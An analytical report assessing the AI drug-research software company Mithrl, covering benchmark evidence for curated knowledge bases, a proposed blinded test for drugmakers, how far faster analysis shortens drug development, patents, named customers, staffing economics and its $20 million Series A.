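Claude Science can already search papers and query databases, so a drugmaker choosing between it and Mithrl needs to know how much Mithrl's curated knowledge adds to search. Suppose a frontier model scores 0.60 from memory, 0.90 with search and 0.96 with Mithrl's knowledge. Mithrl could truthfully advertise a gain of 0.36 over memory alone, but a customer who already had search would be paying for a gain of 0.06. The 0.90 figure is invented, and Mithrl has not published the real one.

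Other companies make this kind of comparison openly. DeSci's *Zero hallucinated citations* compared SciWeave, a product that retrieves papers before it answers, with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 random questions from biology and neuroscience. Neither model had search tools, and DeSci argued that most researchers use them without search. That may be true of someone who types a quick question into a chat window, but a drug company can turn on search for all its scientists, so the comparison is a poor guide for it.

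Comparisons that keep the model the same are more informative. One comes from PubMedFact1k, a benchmark in which a system checks scientific claims and chooses among three verdicts. Wizwand's *Scientific Fact-Checking on PubMedFact1k 3-way* lists an average F1 across the verdicts of 68.5 for GPT-5 Mini alone and 72.5 for the same model with search, a gain of 4 points. The best method on the list, which was more elaborate and also used search, reached 73.7. A different model without search, GPT-o1, scored 71.2, so changing the model brought about two thirds of the gain that search did. If the benchmark has about 1,000 claims, as its name suggests, each score could be off by nearly 3 points in either direction. The benefit from search is probably real but small, and far less than 36 points.

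The OpenScholar study also tested GPT-4o with OpenScholar's library and search method, which improved the model's correctness on questions about the scientific literature by 12%. That is larger than the gain on PubMedFact1k, perhaps because OpenScholar's questions required the model to combine several papers. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, remembered less of the literature than today's models do.

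A study of superconductivity, a field of physics with decades of conflicting papers, offers better evidence for careful selection. For *Expert evaluation of LLM world models*, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2026) built a library of 1,726 papers chosen by specialists and wrote 67 questions that required a deep understanding of the field. Experts rated the answers of six AI systems. The two systems that searched the chosen papers did better than the ordinary commercial models, especially at giving complete and well-supported answers. This is close to what Mithrl promises. However, the six systems did not share one base model, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from the library and how much from the models' own abilities. All six systems are also at least a year old.

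In biology, Biomni and VCWorld also did better with added tools or knowledge, although VCWorld's results were mixed. Training a model on biology has not helped consistently either. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* reports that GPT-Rosalind outperformed the general model GPT-5.4 on only 6 of 11 tasks in LABBench2, a benchmark of practical research work.

Added knowledge can also make answers worse. A model that would have correctly explained how statins affect *HMGCR* from its training alone may get it wrong because the graph contains a mistaken inference. Suppose a model answers 85% of questions correctly without help, and a knowledge base corrects 60% of its wrong answers but spoils 5% of its right ones. The model gains 9 points and loses about 4, for a final score of about 90%. If a new model gets 95% right without help, the same knowledge base, at the same rates, adds 3 points and removes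 almost 5, so the score falls to about 93%.

The figures are invented, but the pattern is a serious problem for any company that sells published knowledge to users of improving models. The company's error rate has to fall as fast as the models' error rates do. The problem is much smaller for a customer's unpublished results, which won't be in even a better model's training data.

### Questions that resemble drug research

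The room for improvement depends on how often general models fail at the work drug researchers do. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) describes one of the most detailed attempts to measure this. The benchmark has 750 tasks, which 173 scientists with doctoral-level training and experience in the biotech or pharmaceutical industry wrote. The tasks cover seven kinds of work, including handling evidence, analyzing data, designing experiments and moving a treatment toward patients. Just over half require the model to use at least one attachment, such as a figure, table or sequence file.

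Each task has its own scoring guide with an average of 25 criteria, such as a correct calculation or a warning about an assay's limits. A model passes a task if it earns at least 70% of the credit. OpenAI accepted only tasks that had either a verifiable answer or at least 90% agreement among expert reviewers. Another 453 reviewers, who had not written any tasks, then judged the benchmark's quality, and in every category more than 96% of their judgments were favorable.

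When the benchmark came out in June, GPT-Rosalind passed 36.1% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 25.7%. Partial credit makes the results look better. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half of the credit on average but passed less than 20% of the time. OpenAI says that in such cases a model may find the relevant evidence but miss an important constraint, or fail to turn its reasoning into a useful decision. If Mithrl's 0.96 is an average rating, the share of its answers that a scientist could act on could likewise be lower.

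Newer models would probably pass more of these tasks, but the gap between 36% and 0.96 suggests that Mithrl's questions were easier than LifeSciBench's or that its raters were more lenient. A knowledge base alone is very unlikely to close that gap, because many of the failures had little to do with missing knowledge. GPT-Rosalind passed only 14.8% of tasks that required a number and 24.0% of those that required a sequence or structure. The strict grading of exact answers may explain some of this. But a DNA strand ordered with one wrong letter is useless, and a larger library of papers would not prevent that mistake.

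Both models also did worse on tasks that included files or web links. GPT-Rosalind's pass rate fell from 45.1% on text-only tasks to 28.1% on these, and GPT-5.5's fell from 29.9% to 21.9%. The tasks with attachments may simply have been harder, which could explain some of the difference. But OpenAI also found that models struggled to extract information from complex figures and large sequence files, so connecting a model to the right document may not be enough. Mithrl has an advantage here if it has already extracted and checked the findings, because the model then receives a short, clear record. If Mithrl used a similar model to extract the findings and nobody checked them, the graph will contain the same mistakes.

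OpenAI sells the model that ranked first on LifeSciBench. The benchmark's tasks are self-contained, whereas real research changes direction as new results arrive. LifeSciBench also did not compare the same model with and without a curated knowledge base. A buyer could ask Mithrl to run similar tasks with its knowledge system on and off, and to report both the pass rate and the average score.

### A test a drugmaker could run

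A large drug company can test Mithrl before Mithrl publishes its methods, by using results that no outsider has seen as questions. OpenAI's work with Dyno Therapeutics set a precedent. The questions could resemble those in *SciPredict*, a benchmark of 405 questions on the outcomes of experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. For X-12, the company might provide the RNA data and ask whether the cells are making more or less cholesterol, which the laboratory has already measured.

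The company should use every suitable experiment it finished in a certain period, perhaps 200, because scientists asked to suggest examples will tend to remember the surprising ones. It then has to remove the answers from everything the systems can search, or a system could score well by finding the laboratory report. Finding old reports is also valuable, but it needs a separate set of questions so that good search isn't mistaken for good scientific judgment.

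Every system in the test should use the same version of the same frontier model and receive the same experimental files. Four arrangements would separate the possible causes of an improvement:

| Arrangement | What the model can use | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | The question and experimental files | The starting point |
| Model with connectors | Literature search, public databases, company records and code | Gain over the model alone: the value of ordinary tools |
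| Mithrl without its knowledge | The same tools, directed by Mithrl's harness | Gain over connectors: the value of the harness |
| Full Mithrl system | The same tools and harness, plus the biomedical world model | Gain over the previous arrangement: the value of curated knowledge |

A buyer would care most about the difference between the full system and the model with connectors. Mithrl can presumably run the third arrangement, because it has already reported a score without its knowledge system. It should also give each arrangement the same time and spending limits, since a model that can run more checks will often do better for that reason alone.

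The questions have to be hard enough to leave room for improvement. The physics test that Tabarrok describes, TheoPhysEval, consisted of 50 unpublished problems that would each typically take a leading specialist up to a day. GPT-6 Astra got no hints but could search the literature and write programs. It got 98% of the final answers right, so even a perfect knowledge base could have added only 2 percentage points. Biology may leave more room, because a model can derive an answer in theoretical physics but often needs data to predict what a cell will do. The company should first try a few questions on the model with connectors, and find harder ones if the model answers nearly all of them correctly.

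Two biologists would grade each answer against the laboratory result, using criteria they had agreed on before seeing any answers. They should not know which arrangement produced which answer. Mithrl's confidence score and distinctive list of evidence could identify its answers, so the company can remove them before grading and ask other people to check later whether the cited papers support the claims. A third biologist can settle disagreements.

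Most of the cost would be the graders' time. Four arrangements answering 200 questions each would produce 800 answers, and if two people each spend 15 minutes on every answer, the grading would take 400 hours. At $3 per answer, the computing would cost $2,400.

Systems also differ in how often they give wrong answers with confidence, which a count of correct answers would miss. Suppose one system gets 170 of the 200 questions right but gives 25 of its 30 wrong answers with confidence. Another gets only 160 right but gives just 8 of its 40 wrong answers with confidence and marks the rest as doubtful. If each confident error leads the company to run a useless $50,000 experiment, the first system's errors cost $1.25 million and the second's cost $400,000, so the company might well prefer the second system.

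Confidence scores are not calibrated the same way across systems, so 0.8 from one may mean the same as 0.95 from another. A fairer method is to rank each system's answers by its own confidence and count the errors among the top 100. The systems should also be allowed to answer that the data are insufficient. The company then has to report how many questions each system answered, because one that declines every question makes no errors.

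Since every arrangement answers the same questions, the company can compare them question by question. Suppose the full system and the model with connectors are both right or both wrong on 178 of the 200 questions. Of the other 22, only the full system is right on 16 and only the model with connectors is right on 6, so the full system has a net gain of 10 questions, or 5 percentage points. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time, so the evidence for a real difference would be fair but not overwhelming. With only 50 questions, a gain of about the same size might come from a split of 4 to 2, which would be almost no evidence of a difference.

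## Does faster analysis bring medicines sooner?

Mithrl promises drugmakers faster research and more accurate answers. In April 2026 Adarsh wrote that the software had made customers' rounds of analysis 8 to 2,000 times faster, with an average of 32 times. The company's mission, Adarsh wrote, was to get customers from idea to IND 50% faster. Adarsh also credited the software with "6+ patents" in 11 months, all owned by customers. Later accounts of the company call these patent filings, which is a smaller claim because an examiner has not yet approved them.

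Mithrl has not been consistent about what became 32 times faster. Adarsh applied the figure to analysis, but on its home page Mithrl applied it to the whole cycle between experiments. Adarsh put the average wait between experiments at 60 days, which would shrink to less than two days if the whole cycle were 32 times faster. Few laboratories could order materials and grow cells that quickly, so the claim about analysis is more plausible.

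The average also depends on how Mithrl calculated it. Suppose 82 of every 83 analyses became 8 times faster and the other became 2,000 times faster. The average speed-up would be 32, but if every analysis had originally taken the same time, the total time would fall only about 8-fold. A typical customer may therefore gain much less than the average suggests, but Mithrl has not published the individual figures needed to check this.

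A director at Aurion Biotech, which develops a cell therapy for damaged corneas, says on Mithrl's home page that Aurion gave the same dataset to Mithrl and an outside consultant. Mithrl delivered matching results in under a week, while the consultant took months. Mithrl's *Single-Cell Analysis* (2026), a case study of an unnamed cell therapy company, describes a very similar test in which human analysts needed more than two months to reach the insights Mithrl reached in less than a week. Aurion fits the description of that company, so both accounts may be of the same test. In another Mithrl case study, *From Data Overload to Decision Advantage* (2026), a senior scientist at a gene therapy company said work that used to take months now takes a day.

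Going from eight or ten weeks to one is a speed-up of about 8 to 10 times, near the bottom of Mithrl's range. This is believable because much of the original time was probably spent waiting for a specialist who had other work to do. The agreement with human analysts is reassuring, although Mithrl chose which customers to quote and two analyses can contain the same mistake. Since the software and the analysts reached the same conclusions, the benefit in these tests was time.

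### How much a faster step shortens the whole

Analysis is only part of the wait between two experiments. Somebody also has to decide what to do next, get the budget approved, order materials and grow cells. If these steps happen one after another, then

new wait = time for everything else + analysis time / speed-up

Mithrl has not published a measured breakdown of the 60 days, so the table uses three assumed ones.

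| Days of analysis in a 60-day wait (assumed) | Wait if analysis is 8 times faster | 32 times faster | 2,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 47 days | 45 days | 45 days |
| 30 | 34 days | 31 days | 30 days |
| 48 | 18 days | 14 days | 12 days |

The last row is close to the best case for Mithrl. It corresponds to Mithrl's 2024 claim that scientists spend up to 80% of their time on data analysis and administrative tasks. That figure includes administration, and it describes working hours, which may differ from how many days a project waits.

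Most of the benefit comes from the first 8-fold speedup. Going from a 32-fold to a 2,000-fold speedup saves at most another day and a half, and a biologist who spends two days checking the result would cancel that saving. A drugmaker comparing two fast products should therefore care more about which one needs less checking.

Mithrl's goal for the IND follows from its figures only under generous assumptions. Six years contain about 36 waits of 60 days. If each fell to 31 days, the six years would become a little over three, almost exactly the halving Mithrl wants. But this calculation assumes that discovery consists entirely of back-to-back waits, that analysis takes up half of each, and that experiments take no time. Chemists have to make the compounds, animal studies run for weeks or months, and the company has to manufacture the drug to a standard the regulator accepts. Faster analysis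 of sequencing data does little to shorten these steps.

Even if Mithrl reached its goal, the path to approval would shorten by a smaller share. If a drug takes twelve years, six of them before human trials, halving those six cuts the total by 25%. Published figures imply slightly smaller reductions. In *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly estimated 5.5 years from the start of the search for a compound to the first human trial, and another 8 to launch. Halving the 5.5 years would cut the total by about 20%. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, reported in 2021 that drugs took an average of 10.5 years from phase 1 to approval. Adding the six-year average that Axios gives for the earlier stages brings the total to 16.5 years, so saving three years would cut it by 18%. Three years would still matter a great deal to patients, and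 to a company whose patents are running out.

Some evidence suggests that AI has already saved time before trials. *Emerging Legal Terrain*, an article from the law firm Fenwick, cites a 2022 paper by Jayatunga and colleagues, who found that AI-driven projects reached the preclinical phase within four years on average, compared with the usual five to six. The companies may have picked easier projects, such as those with well-studied targets, so AI may not account for all of the time saved. The data also predate today's frontier models.

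Other time savings have come from steps that Mithrl's analysis software does not cover. Ganesh reports that Inductive Bio's platform repeatedly improved molecules that reached the clinic in half the time, with 50% fewer designs to make and test. Dogum, in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, describes how PsiThera, which uses AI and physics-based simulation, took a drug program from finding its first active compounds to refining the best ones in four months. Udinmwen (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*, reports a saving that would cut a two-week document review by about 12 days, a welcome but small gain in a program that lasts more than a decade.

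### The dispute over the bottleneck

Mithrl argues in both case studies that the bottleneck in biology has moved from producing data to interpreting it. Single-cell sequencing, which measures the RNA of each cell separately, can produce data on many thousands of cells in one experiment. Laboratory scientists who can't write code then wait weeks or months for the few colleagues who can. For the cell therapy company, the analysis alone took 56 to 70 days, about as long as Adarsh's entire average wait. If such a company needed three rounds of sequencing in a row to choose a target, saving eight weeks on each would let it decide almost half a year sooner.

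This argument is convincing for companies with a backlog of sequencing data but less so for the industry as a whole, and some of the counterevidence comes from Mithrl's lead investor. *Single-Cell Analysis* says that data are no longer scarce, but Ganesh argues that biological AI most needs new experimental data designed for particular tasks. Both can be right, because a laboratory may have more RNA data than it can interpret and still lack the one measurement, such as cholesterol production in the X-12 example, that would settle a question.

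Investors have put more money into speeding up experiments than into Mithrl. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*, describes a plan for an automated American laboratory to do drug chemistry that companies now send to China. SiliconANGLE's *Medra, a developer of AI-powered lab robots and scientists to advance drug* (2025) reports a $52 million round for a company whose robots run real experiments to test ideas generated by AI models. Laboratories cost more to build than software, so the sums are a poor measure of which approach investors think is better, but they suggest that many investors see experiments as a serious constraint.

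According to Ganesh, chemists often design hundreds or thousands of variants of a molecule, which others then try to make and test. Ganesh estimates that about 80% of this work for American biotech companies goes to two Chinese suppliers. If each round of making and testing took six weeks and the analysis took one day, making the analysis instantaneous would shorten the round by about 2%.

Clinical trials, which Ganesh describes as the slowest and costliest stage, are an even bigger constraint. He expects large drugmakers' slow purchasing to delay the use of AI in trials. Software for running trials also has to pass thousands of test cases and come with hundreds of validation documents. Regulators could shorten some of the waiting. The Food and Drug Administration has started pilot trials with AstraZeneca and Amgen in which it can follow safety signals and results as they emerge, before the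 usual reporting dates. But a trial meant to show whether a drug prevents heart attacks over three years will still take at least three years.

Better analysis can make trials smaller by identifying the patients most likely to benefit. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to 1 / (effect size)². If a drug works in only half of patients, the average effect in an unselected group is half as large as it is among responders. A trial that used a reliable biomarker to enroll only responders could therefore need about a quarter as many people, although the drug's developer would have to screen about two people for each one enrolled. Adarsh lists finding biomarkers and sorting patients into groups among the things customers use Mithrl for. This is probably the most direct way its software could shorten the clinical half of development, but Mithrl has not published an example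 of a trial it made smaller.

### Eroom's Law

History gives another reason to doubt that faster steps will produce more drugs. The number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's Law in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (2012). "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backward, after the law that describes the steady improvement of computer chips. As a formula,

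drugs per billion dollars after t years = starting number × 2^(−t/9)

After 27 years at that rate, the same money buys one eighth as many new drugs.

Many individual steps became far faster over the same period. Scannell and colleagues noted that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s, and that DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. They suspected that the industry had relied too heavily on testing huge numbers of compounds against isolated targets, which did not show whether a target mattered in patients. Faster laboratory work also does not help with two other problems they identified, more cautious regulators and the growing stock of good, cheap older drugs that every new one has to beat.

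The decline stopped around 2010. Ringel, Scannell and colleagues offered several explanations in *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), including better information about targets, some of it from human genetics. Ganesh is confident that AI will reverse the long-term trend. The record suggests AI is more likely to do this by helping researchers choose better targets and drugs than by speeding up the work on them.

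### Choosing better candidates

Adarsh's April essay includes the widely used figure that 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials. If each candidate has a probability p of approval, a company needs on average 1/p candidates for each approved drug, which is ten at 10% and about seven at 15%. A company with ten candidates at 10% each still has a 35% chance that all of them fail. If each candidate costs an assumed $100 million in the clinic, raising the approval rate from 10% to 15% lowers the average clinical cost of an approved drug from $1 billion to about $670 million.

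Faster analysis can bring drug approvals forward without increasing their number. Suppose a company has the money to test 20 candidates in clinical trials. At a 10% success rate, it can expect two approvals. Halving the six years before trials would bring both forward by three years, while raising the success rate to 15% would add a third expected approval. Working faster could also produce more candidates, but the company would need more money to test them.

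The two aims can support each other. A team that gets its results a month sooner can run another experiment before it commits to a target. It can also move on early with weaker evidence. If its success rate then fell from 10% to 8%, it would need 12.5 candidates per approval instead of 10. Mithrl's customers could do either, and the company's published claims do not include how often those customers' decisions turned out to be right.

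The best-known way to improve the odds is to pick targets with support from human genetics. People born with a faulty copy of the PCSK9 gene, for example, have low LDL cholesterol and fewer heart attacks, which suggested that a drug that blocks the PCSK9 protein would help others. People inherit their genes before any disease begins, so the disease cannot have caused the genetic difference. An RNA difference between healthy and diseased tissue is weaker evidence, because the disease may have caused it.

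*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel et al., 2024) found that drugs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase 1 to launch as drugs without it. The 10% average success rate already includes some supported drugs, so using genetics would not raise a company's rate to 26%. If we assume that a fifth of candidates have support now, the ratio implies success rates of about 20% with it and 7.6% without it. Raising the supported share to half would lift the average to 13.6%, or one approval for about every seven candidates.

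AstraZeneca also saw encouraging results after it introduced stricter criteria for its projects, including stronger evidence for the target and a clearer idea of which patients would benefit. *Impact of a five-dimensional framework on R&D productivity at AstraZeneca* (Morgan et al., 2018) reports that the share of drug candidates that got through phase 3 rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. Other things changed at the company between those periods, so the criteria may not explain the whole increase. But the increase is far larger than the improvement from 10% to 15% in the calculation above, and AstraZeneca achieved it before today's AI models existed.

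Mithrl's software could help companies apply such criteria by collecting the genetic evidence for a target and the results that count against it. Much of that evidence is public, though, so a frontier model with connectors can look it up too.

### AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials

*How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in July 2026 that few AI-discovered drugs had reached clinical trials. Those drugs tended to do better than traditional ones in phase 1, but the advantage might not last in later testing.

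*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) reports a phase 1 success rate of 80% to 90% for AI-discovered drugs, compared with 52% across the industry in the Biotechnology Innovation Organization's data. In phase 2, the rate was about 40%, against an industry average of 29%, but only ten AI-discovered drugs had finished that phase. Four of the ten succeeded, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 17% to 69%, so the true rate could be well below the industry's.

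A high success rate in phase 1 suggests that AI helps chemists design molecules that the body tolerates and absorbs well, but it gives little information about whether the drugs act on the right targets. The gain could still be valuable. In the industry data, the chances of getting through the three phases and approval multiply to

0.52 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 = 7.9%

Raising only the phase 1 success rate to 85% would raise the overall chance of approval to 12.9% and reduce the number of candidates needed per approval from about 13 to 8. This assumes that the additional drugs that pass phase 1 do as well in later phases as the others, and the phase 2 data are too limited to test that.

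Results vary from drug to drug. Insilico Medicine used AI both to find the target and to design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. In *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Xu and colleagues described a 12-week phase 2 trial of the drug in 71 patients. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by 98 milliliters on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 milliliters on placebo. Those two groups had only 18 and 17 patients, so a larger trial has to confirm the result. By contrast, a drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics identified with AI did not get beyond an early trial, according to Bilodeau.

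Enveda, one of Anthropic's partners, uses AI to search plants and microbes for promising molecules. Wu (2026) reports in *Enveda, an AI drugmaker, banks $311M in venture funding* that the company has three drugs in human testing and released phase 1 data this year on two programs, for eczema and obesity. Its chief executive, Viswa Colluru, argued that drugs with new mechanisms help patients more than small improvements on existing drugs. Drugs that work in a new way are also riskier, because nobody has yet shown that their targets matter in people.

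None of these drugs is known to have come from Mithrl's software, and most of the companies used AI to design or find molecules rather than to interpret omics data, so their results are only indirect evidence about Mithrl. Drugs that its customers started developing after the 2024 launch would mostly still be in preclinical work, so a lack of clinical results so far should not count against the company. Dogum doubts that AI will cure most diseases within ten years, even with much better models, because too much about biology is still unknown.

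### What a patent filing shows

Patents usually appear before trial results, so they are attractive as early evidence. A filing shows that a company thought an idea was worth paying legal fees to protect. Before granting a patent, an examiner must find that the invention is new, useful and not obvious to a specialist, and that the application explains how to make and use it. Examiners do not assess whether a drug works in patients, and most patented compounds never become medicines.

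A medicine can also be valuable when its maker's patent claims are weak. In 2023 the US Supreme Court struck down Amgen's broad patent claims on antibodies that block PCSK9, because the company had not explained how to make all of the antibodies it claimed. Amgen's own antibody is an effective, approved drug.

The number of filings is also hard to interpret because one invention can lead to several applications, for example in the United States, Europe and Japan. Six filings might come from two discoveries. Mithrl has not identified the customers or the inventions, so outsiders cannot check whether the software produced the central idea or helped with one supporting analysis, or whether the customers would have found the same thing without it. The chief executive quoted in *Single-Cell Analysis* credits Mithrl with helping to identify something new that the executive's company could protect.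 This is better evidence than the count alone, but that company is anonymous.

AI also makes it harder to say who made an invention. *Eight on AI* (2024), a guide from the law firm Goodwin, advises that at least one human should have contributed materially to every claim in a patent. The US patent office replaced its guidance on AI in November 2025, but a human must still have conceived the invention. If a system proposes a target and a scientist only approves it, the patent may be open to challenge. Fenwick recommends that companies record what people did beyond checking the AI's output. Mithrl's audit record could help if it shows which ideas came from the scientists.

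Fenwick also warns that an AI supplier's employees may count as inventors if they contribute to the idea behind an invention, so customers should negotiate ownership in advance. Mithrl's engineers work closely with customers, so this is a practical concern, but Adarsh says the customers own the patents entirely, which suggests that Mithrl's contracts cover it.

Some of the filings may soon be public. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after its first filing date. If Adarsh's 11 months ended just before the April 2026 essay, the applications should appear between about November 2026 and October 2027. They don't have to mention Mithrl, so a reader would have to know the customers' names to find them.

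## Will drugmakers buy this from an independent company?

Very few companies have publicly confirmed that they use Mithrl's software. According to DevCuration, Mithrl says its customers include top-10 drug companies, biotechs with drugs in clinical trials, and genomics companies, but the funding announcement named none of them. In a sales job ad, Mithrl claimed customers on three continents, from small biotechs to one of the five largest drugmakers.

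### The customers with names

The biggest companies named as Mithrl's partners are Johnson & Johnson and Roche, which Ganesh listed in a June essay. Both are among the ten largest drug companies, so they would fit Mithrl's own description. But neither appears to have confirmed a partnership publicly, and Ganesh did not explain what they use the software for. "Partner" could mean anything from a company-wide contract to a free trial by one team.

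Ganesh also had an interest in making Mithrl look successful. The job site Rocketlist listed Obvious among Mithrl's investors while still giving the company's total funding as $4 million, so Obvious had probably invested, or agreed to, before the September announcement.

The drugmakers' silence is only weak evidence against Ganesh's claim, because large companies rarely announce which software they buy. In January, Johnson & Johnson did publicize an agreement with another AI company, Isomorphic Labs, to look for drugs against several targets (Isomorphic Labs, 2026), but a joint search for drugs is bigger news than a software contract. A prospective customer can settle the matter by asking Mithrl to arrange a call with someone at either drugmaker.

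Mithrl's best-documented user is Elephas, which keeps small pieces of patients' tumors alive outside the body, exposes them to immunotherapy, and measures the cytokines (signaling proteins) that immune cells release in response. Only about one in five patients given immunotherapy responds, so a test that identified responders in advance would be valuable. Elephas (2026) announced a "scientific collaboration" in which Mithrl's software designs and runs analyses of these measurements and combines them with outside datasets. The two companies planned to present a poster on the response to PD-1 inhibitors, drugs that release a brake on immune cells, at a major cancer conference in April. Hinco Gierman, Elephas's chief scientific officer, praised how quickly Mithrl produced new insights.

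This confirms that another company found the software useful enough to present results with Mithrl. The companies did not disclose financial terms, according to The Pharma Letter, so it is unclear whether Elephas pays for the software. Elephas is also slightly outside Mithrl's main market, because Elephas's business is testing tumors. In June, The Pharma Letter listed further deployments at drug companies among the things to watch for, partly because they would make Mithrl less dependent on a single partner.

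Aurion Biotech, whose director compared Mithrl with a consultant, is the clearest example of a named drug developer using the product. Most other accounts are anonymous. Adarsh said in Mendelspod's *How AI Is Doing Science* that a team at a drug company identified new biomarkers in 15 minutes, and that this would normally take months. The team would still have to check the biomarkers in other patients.

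Mithrl also says that one partner calculated savings of tens of thousands of hours and millions of dollars. The figures are consistent, since 20,000 hours at $100 an hour would be $2 million. But 20,000 hours is about a year's work for ten people, so the partner must have a lot of data to analyze, or have counted analyses it would never have paid people to do.

### Software or labor

Mithrl provides staff along with its software. Its engineers install the product in each customer's cloud. Another of its job advertisements, *Application Scientist*, describes a role for scientists with doctorates, who design and run analyses, help customers interpret the results, train new users and join sales calls. Ganesh considers this combination of software and staff necessary, and suggests that "Forward Deployed Scientists" could become a popular job for people with biology PhDs.

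Having a scientist work with the X-12 team is a sensible way to win a drugmaker's trust. The scientist can ask what the team's sample labels mean, so the software doesn't have to infer it. The customer also has somebody to question when an answer looks wrong. Every drugmaker has different assays, data and rules, so a product that hasn't been adapted to them might not work at all.

Employees are expensive, so Mithrl's margin depends on how many each customer needs. Suppose a customer pays $500,000 a year, each employee costs $250,000 including benefits and equipment, and other costs are $50,000 per customer. If the customer needs one and a half employees, Mithrl keeps $75,000, or 15% of the price. If later customers need only 0.3 of an employee each, it keeps $375,000, or 75%, which is typical of an established software company. Serving 30 customers would take 45 employees at the first staffing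 level and nine at the second.

A company can drift into selling labor without noticing, because its customers are happy. If a Mithrl scientist corrects mismatched sample numbers by hand, the customer gets a good analysis, but the next customer will need the same help. Turning the correction into an automatic check should make the next installation easier. DevCuration identified this as Mithrl's central challenge after the Series A, and the company seems to be aware of it. Mithrl advertised in 2025 for installation engineers who would build tools to make deployments "faster, more reliable, and more repeatable", and write templates and guides for later ones.

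The jobs listed on Rocketlist also suggest that Mithrl is trying to build a product. Judging by their titles, nine of the 16 open roles were for building or testing the software, four were in sales and marketing, and only three were for working with customers on installation and analysis. But one advertisement can lead to several hires, and engineers hired to build the product may end up helping customers.

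Mithrl could show that its deployments are becoming repeatable by publishing how long they take, from contract signing to the first analysis the customer's own scientists run. If the first large drugmaker took 16 weeks and the fifth took four, that would be good evidence. A fall in the average would mean less if Mithrl had started selling to small biotechs, which have fewer systems to connect.

It could also report how many hours its staff spend on each customer after installation, including unbilled work, and what share of analyses customers run without help. If that share is still low after a year, the customer is buying a consulting service with good software.

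Renewals would be the most convincing evidence, particularly if customers pay full price after a discounted trial and start using the software in more teams. But with so few customers, even a high renewal rate would leave a lot of doubt. If five of the first six customers renewed, the 95% Wilson interval for the long-run renewal rate would be 44% to 97%.

Mithrl has published only one growth figure, and it is too vague to settle these questions. The company claims in its job advertisements that revenue grew 12-fold in a year, which could mean a rise from $50,000 to $600,000 or from $500,000 to $6 million. The figure also doesn't separate software revenue from any consulting revenue.

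### How long $20 million lasts

Adarsh expects the new money to last roughly 24 to 28 months, according to DevCuration's account of the Axios report. Spread over that time, $20 million comes to about $710,000 to $830,000 a month, not counting revenue or any earlier cash.

That is much more than the team needed before the round. Rocketlist put Mithrl's headcount at 12. Mithrl advertised salaries of $135,000 to $175,000 for the application scientist and $150,000 to $200,000 for the installation engineer, so $250,000 is a reasonable guess at the full annual cost of each employee. The whole team would then cost $250,000 a month, and $20 million would cover that for more than six years.

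The shorter runway therefore implies that Mithrl plans to hire. If it filled all 16 open roles, its 28 employees would cost about $580,000 a month, leaving $130,000 to $250,000 a month for computing, rent, lawyers and everything else. The estimate is plausible for a company that wants to more than double in size, although Mithrl would spend less at first, while it was still recruiting.

Revenue could make the $20 million last considerably longer. A company that spends $800,000 a month and earns nothing would use up that amount in 25 months. If customers paid it $200,000 a month, the money would last 33 months. Adarsh's estimate may already include some expected revenue, in which case Mithrl plans to spend more than $830,000 a month or has allowed for slow sales.

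The money would run out between September 2028 and January 2029. Startups usually begin looking for their next investment at least six months earlier, so Mithrl will probably need good evidence by the spring or summer of 2028. Drugmakers buy slowly (Ganesh calls the pace "glacial"). If a company began talking to Mithrl on the day of the announcement, took nine months to approve the purchase and three to install the software, and then signed up for a year, it would not decide whether to renew until September 2028. Most of the evidence on renewals will therefore have to come from existing customers.

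### The round beside other financings

Mithrl's Series A was about average in size for its field. DevCuration counted 16 health care AI investment rounds over 30 days, totaling $326.4 million, or an average of $20.4 million each.

Helical, which also sells software to drugmakers, is probably the closest comparison to Mithrl. SiliconANGLE's *Helical raises $10M to bridge the gap between foundation models* (2026) describes its product as a way for drug companies to use biological foundation models in work they can repeat and defend. The system has one part for biologists and another for machine-learning engineers. Helical raised half as much as Mithrl, but it has a public collaboration with Pfizer to find signs in blood that predict whether a drug will be safe. Altis Labs, which sells AI software for cancer drug trials, announced its Series A two days after Mithrl announced its round, according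 to Breymeyer (2026) in *Altis Labs raises $25M for AI cancer trial endpoint*.

Companies that build predictive models often have to pay for experiments as well as computing. Rivercell plans to film living cells throughout each experiment and then measure their gene activity, because it believes existing datasets too often record a single moment in too few cell types. Dina says part of its seed money will pay for a larger laboratory in Paris.

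Biohub is a nonprofit founded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, so its funding is not comparable with an investment in a startup. pharmaphorum's *Biohub raises $1.8bn for its 'virtual biology' initiative* (2026) explains that much of the $1.8 billion consists of data, computing and measurement technology. The US Department of Energy is contributing more than $500 million over five years. The National Institutes of Health is providing datasets and other resources that cost the government more than $500 million to develop. Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta are together investing $300 million. These contributions come to about $1.3 billion, so the total probably also includes the $500 million that Biohub announced in April.

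The largest sums go to companies that develop their own drugs. Wu reported Enveda's round in September, and *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026) described Isomorphic's two rounds as the biggest in biotech this year. Isomorphic, which came out of Google's parent Alphabet, raised the second during a sell-off of technology stocks.

| What the organization does | Organization | Funding announced in 2026 |
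|---|---|---|
| Sells software to drugmakers | Helical | $10 million seed round, April |
| | Mithrl | $20 million Series A, September |
| | Altis Labs | $25 million Series A, September |
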